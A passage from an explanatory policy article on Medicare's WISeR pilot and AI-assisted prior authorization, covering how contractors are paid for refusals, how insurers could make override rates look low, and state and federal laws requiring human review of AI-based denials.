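Fraud can also harm patients. CMS cites a 2019 study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. KFF reports that 7.3 percent of traditional Medicare's payments in 2026, or $34 billion, did not meet its requirements. That figure includes payments that only lacked paperwork, so it is not an estimate of fraud.

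Software can also apply a rule more consistently than a large group of reviewers, and it can approve clear cases immediately. Humata's chief executive says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval. Patients benefit from that speed if it is real, but the figure excludes requests the software found unsupported. If a rule is wrong, applying it consistently gives every patient it covers the same wrong answer.

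The acceptable override rate therefore depends on the service. A rate of 30 percent might be too low for a product with widespread fraud and far too high for an established surgical procedure. Even Abe Sutton, the official in charge of WISeR, told KFF Health News that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. An overseer should limit the share of overrides that are wrong and the share of unjustified requests that are approved, and accept whatever override rate results.

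### How WISeR pays for refusals

WISeR pays private companies for refusals that stand. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the steps in the calculation, which amount to

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in that region on an encounter that includes the service. The discount accounts for claims that Medicare's contractors would have refused anyway. For example, if they used to refuse 3 percent of claims for a service, CMS deducts 3 percent. The payment rate is the company's share of the remaining savings. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites EFF's allegation that the share is up to 20 percent. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* gives a figure of up to 25 percent.

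The quality multiplier reduces payment if a company is slow or inaccurate, but low scores cut payment by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records EFF obtained. With a benchmark of $1,000, a 3 percent discount and a 20 percent share, a company earns $194 per refusal at full quality and about $175 after the largest cut. A company that issued 100 correct refusals at full quality would earn $19,400. If it also issued 12 wrongful refusals that were not overturned, it would earn about $19,560 even after the largest cut. To remove the gain, the cut would have to be at least as large as the share of paid refusals that are wrong.

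This example leaves out CMS's other safeguards. The company loses its payment if it approves the request on resubmission or if an appeal succeeds. It also pays for reviewing every resubmission and gets paid only once for a series of refusals of the same service. If 60 percent of wrongful refusals were reversed, the company would need about 28 wrongful refusals for every 100 correct ones to make up for the largest cut. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the program.

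Most of these safeguards work only if the doctor or patient persists. If they give up, the payment formula treats a wrongful refusal the same as averted waste, and only CMS's audits might reveal the error. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which opposes the program, says the released records include a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS has used some of its powers. In March, it told Virtix, the company for Washington State, that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions", according to Hanson. It also warned Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines. These letters show that CMS was monitoring the companies, but they don't establish whether any particular refusal was wrong.

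### Lowering the measured rate without helping patients

If regulators start judging insurers by their override rates, insurers will have a reason to make those rates look low. For example, an insurer that receives 1,000 requests and overrides 40 could halve its measured rate in several ways.

| What happens to 20 of the 40 patients | Measured override rate | Extra count that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
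| Their doctors expect a refusal and never file | 20 of 980 (2.0%) | Services delivered per 1,000 members, and drafts that doctors never submitted |
| The insurer labels their refusals "incomplete" and excludes them | 20 of 980 (2.0%) | Requests closed without a medical decision, and whether those patients later received the service |
| The insurer persuades their doctors to request something else | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | Differences between the doctor's original order and the submitted request |

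In every row, the same 40 patients go without the care that their doctors first recommended.

A Medicare Advantage insurer would gain from deterring requests, because it saves money whether it refuses a treatment or the doctor never asks for it. A WISeR company earns nothing from a request that nobody files, so its incentive is to issue formal refusals. WISeR doctors can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and send the claim afterwards. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. If the doctor doesn't send the medical records within 45 days, the claim is denied. An overseer who counted only prior authorization refusals would miss these denials.

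Some relabelling would be hard to detect from WISeR's ordinary totals. CMS's guide for the companies allows them to dismiss a request that has an invalid patient number or missing billing details. They don't review dismissed requests for medical necessity, and the doctor has to file again as if for the first time. The totals therefore wouldn't count the dismissal as a refusal or the next request as a resubmission. Linking requests by patient and service would show how often dismissed requests were filed again.

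The guide also lets companies offer, as an optional service, "real-time nudging toward evidence-based care" while a doctor is still filling in a request. This could help doctors avoid unsuitable treatments or add a missing document, but it could also discourage valid requests before any disagreement is recorded. Companies should disclose such services to CMS, which could ask them to save the draft request as it stood before and after each nudge.

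Delay can also lower the override rate, because unanswered requests are not yet counted as refusals. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Before WISeR, the same hospitals had completed the procedures in about two weeks. A weekly count of open requests, sorted by age, would show a growing backlog even if the rate looked normal.

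### Laws that require a human decision

Several laws require a person to make or review refusals, and the measurements can help to test whether that person exercises any judgment.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage plans must consider each patient's circumstances | In force since January 2024 | Whether decisions differ among patients with the same projection but different medical needs |
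| In WISeR, a clinician must review every refusal | In force since January 2026 | Conditional override rate and re-review results for each clinician |
| California's SB 1120: only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 | Refusals that a qualified person signed, and the quarterly report for each tool |
| Nebraska's LB 77: insurers may not refuse care based solely on AI | In force since January 2026 | Refusals with no human review, and decisions with the output hidden |
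| Arizona's HB 2175: medical directors must use independent judgment | In force since July 2026 | Decisions by the same kind of reviewer with the output shown and hidden |
| EU AI Act: people must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products | How often overseers catch deliberately planted errors |

The Medicare rule is the most relevant to tools such as nH Predict. CMS said in 2024 that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quoted in *AI-Generated Denials*, thought CMS's guidance was still not specific enough about keeping the technology separate from decisions. An auditor could make the rule more concrete by pairing patients who have the same projection but whom a blind panel judged to need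 different amounts of care. If the insurer ends coverage on the same day for both patients in nearly every pair, their individual needs probably had little effect on its decisions.

California's law also bars a tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients and requires insurers to review its performance periodically. The law does not specify which rates to calculate, so a regulator could ask for the quarterly report described above. Maryland has had a law similar to Nebraska's since October 2025. In March 2026, Indiana passed a bill that bars insurers from using automation to reduce a claim to a cheaper billing code on medical grounds unless a person reviews the patient's record. These state laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or WISeR.

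WISeR's rule may not last the pilot's planned six years. In May, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted to Congress the document that launched the pilot, and said the document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. Hanson reports that a House committee approved a bill to block WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. The law that currently funds the government expires on December 11.

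An insurer can nominally satisfy a ban on refusals based "solely" on AI by having a doctor sign every refusal. Arizona's stricter law, according to Crowell & Moring, requires clinical staff to "individually review" each refusal and bars medical directors from relying solely on recommendations from any other source. The randomized trial described earlier could test whether they comply. If reviewers refused 60 percent of flagged requests with the output hidden and 95 percent with it shown, the insurer would struggle to show that their judgment was independent.
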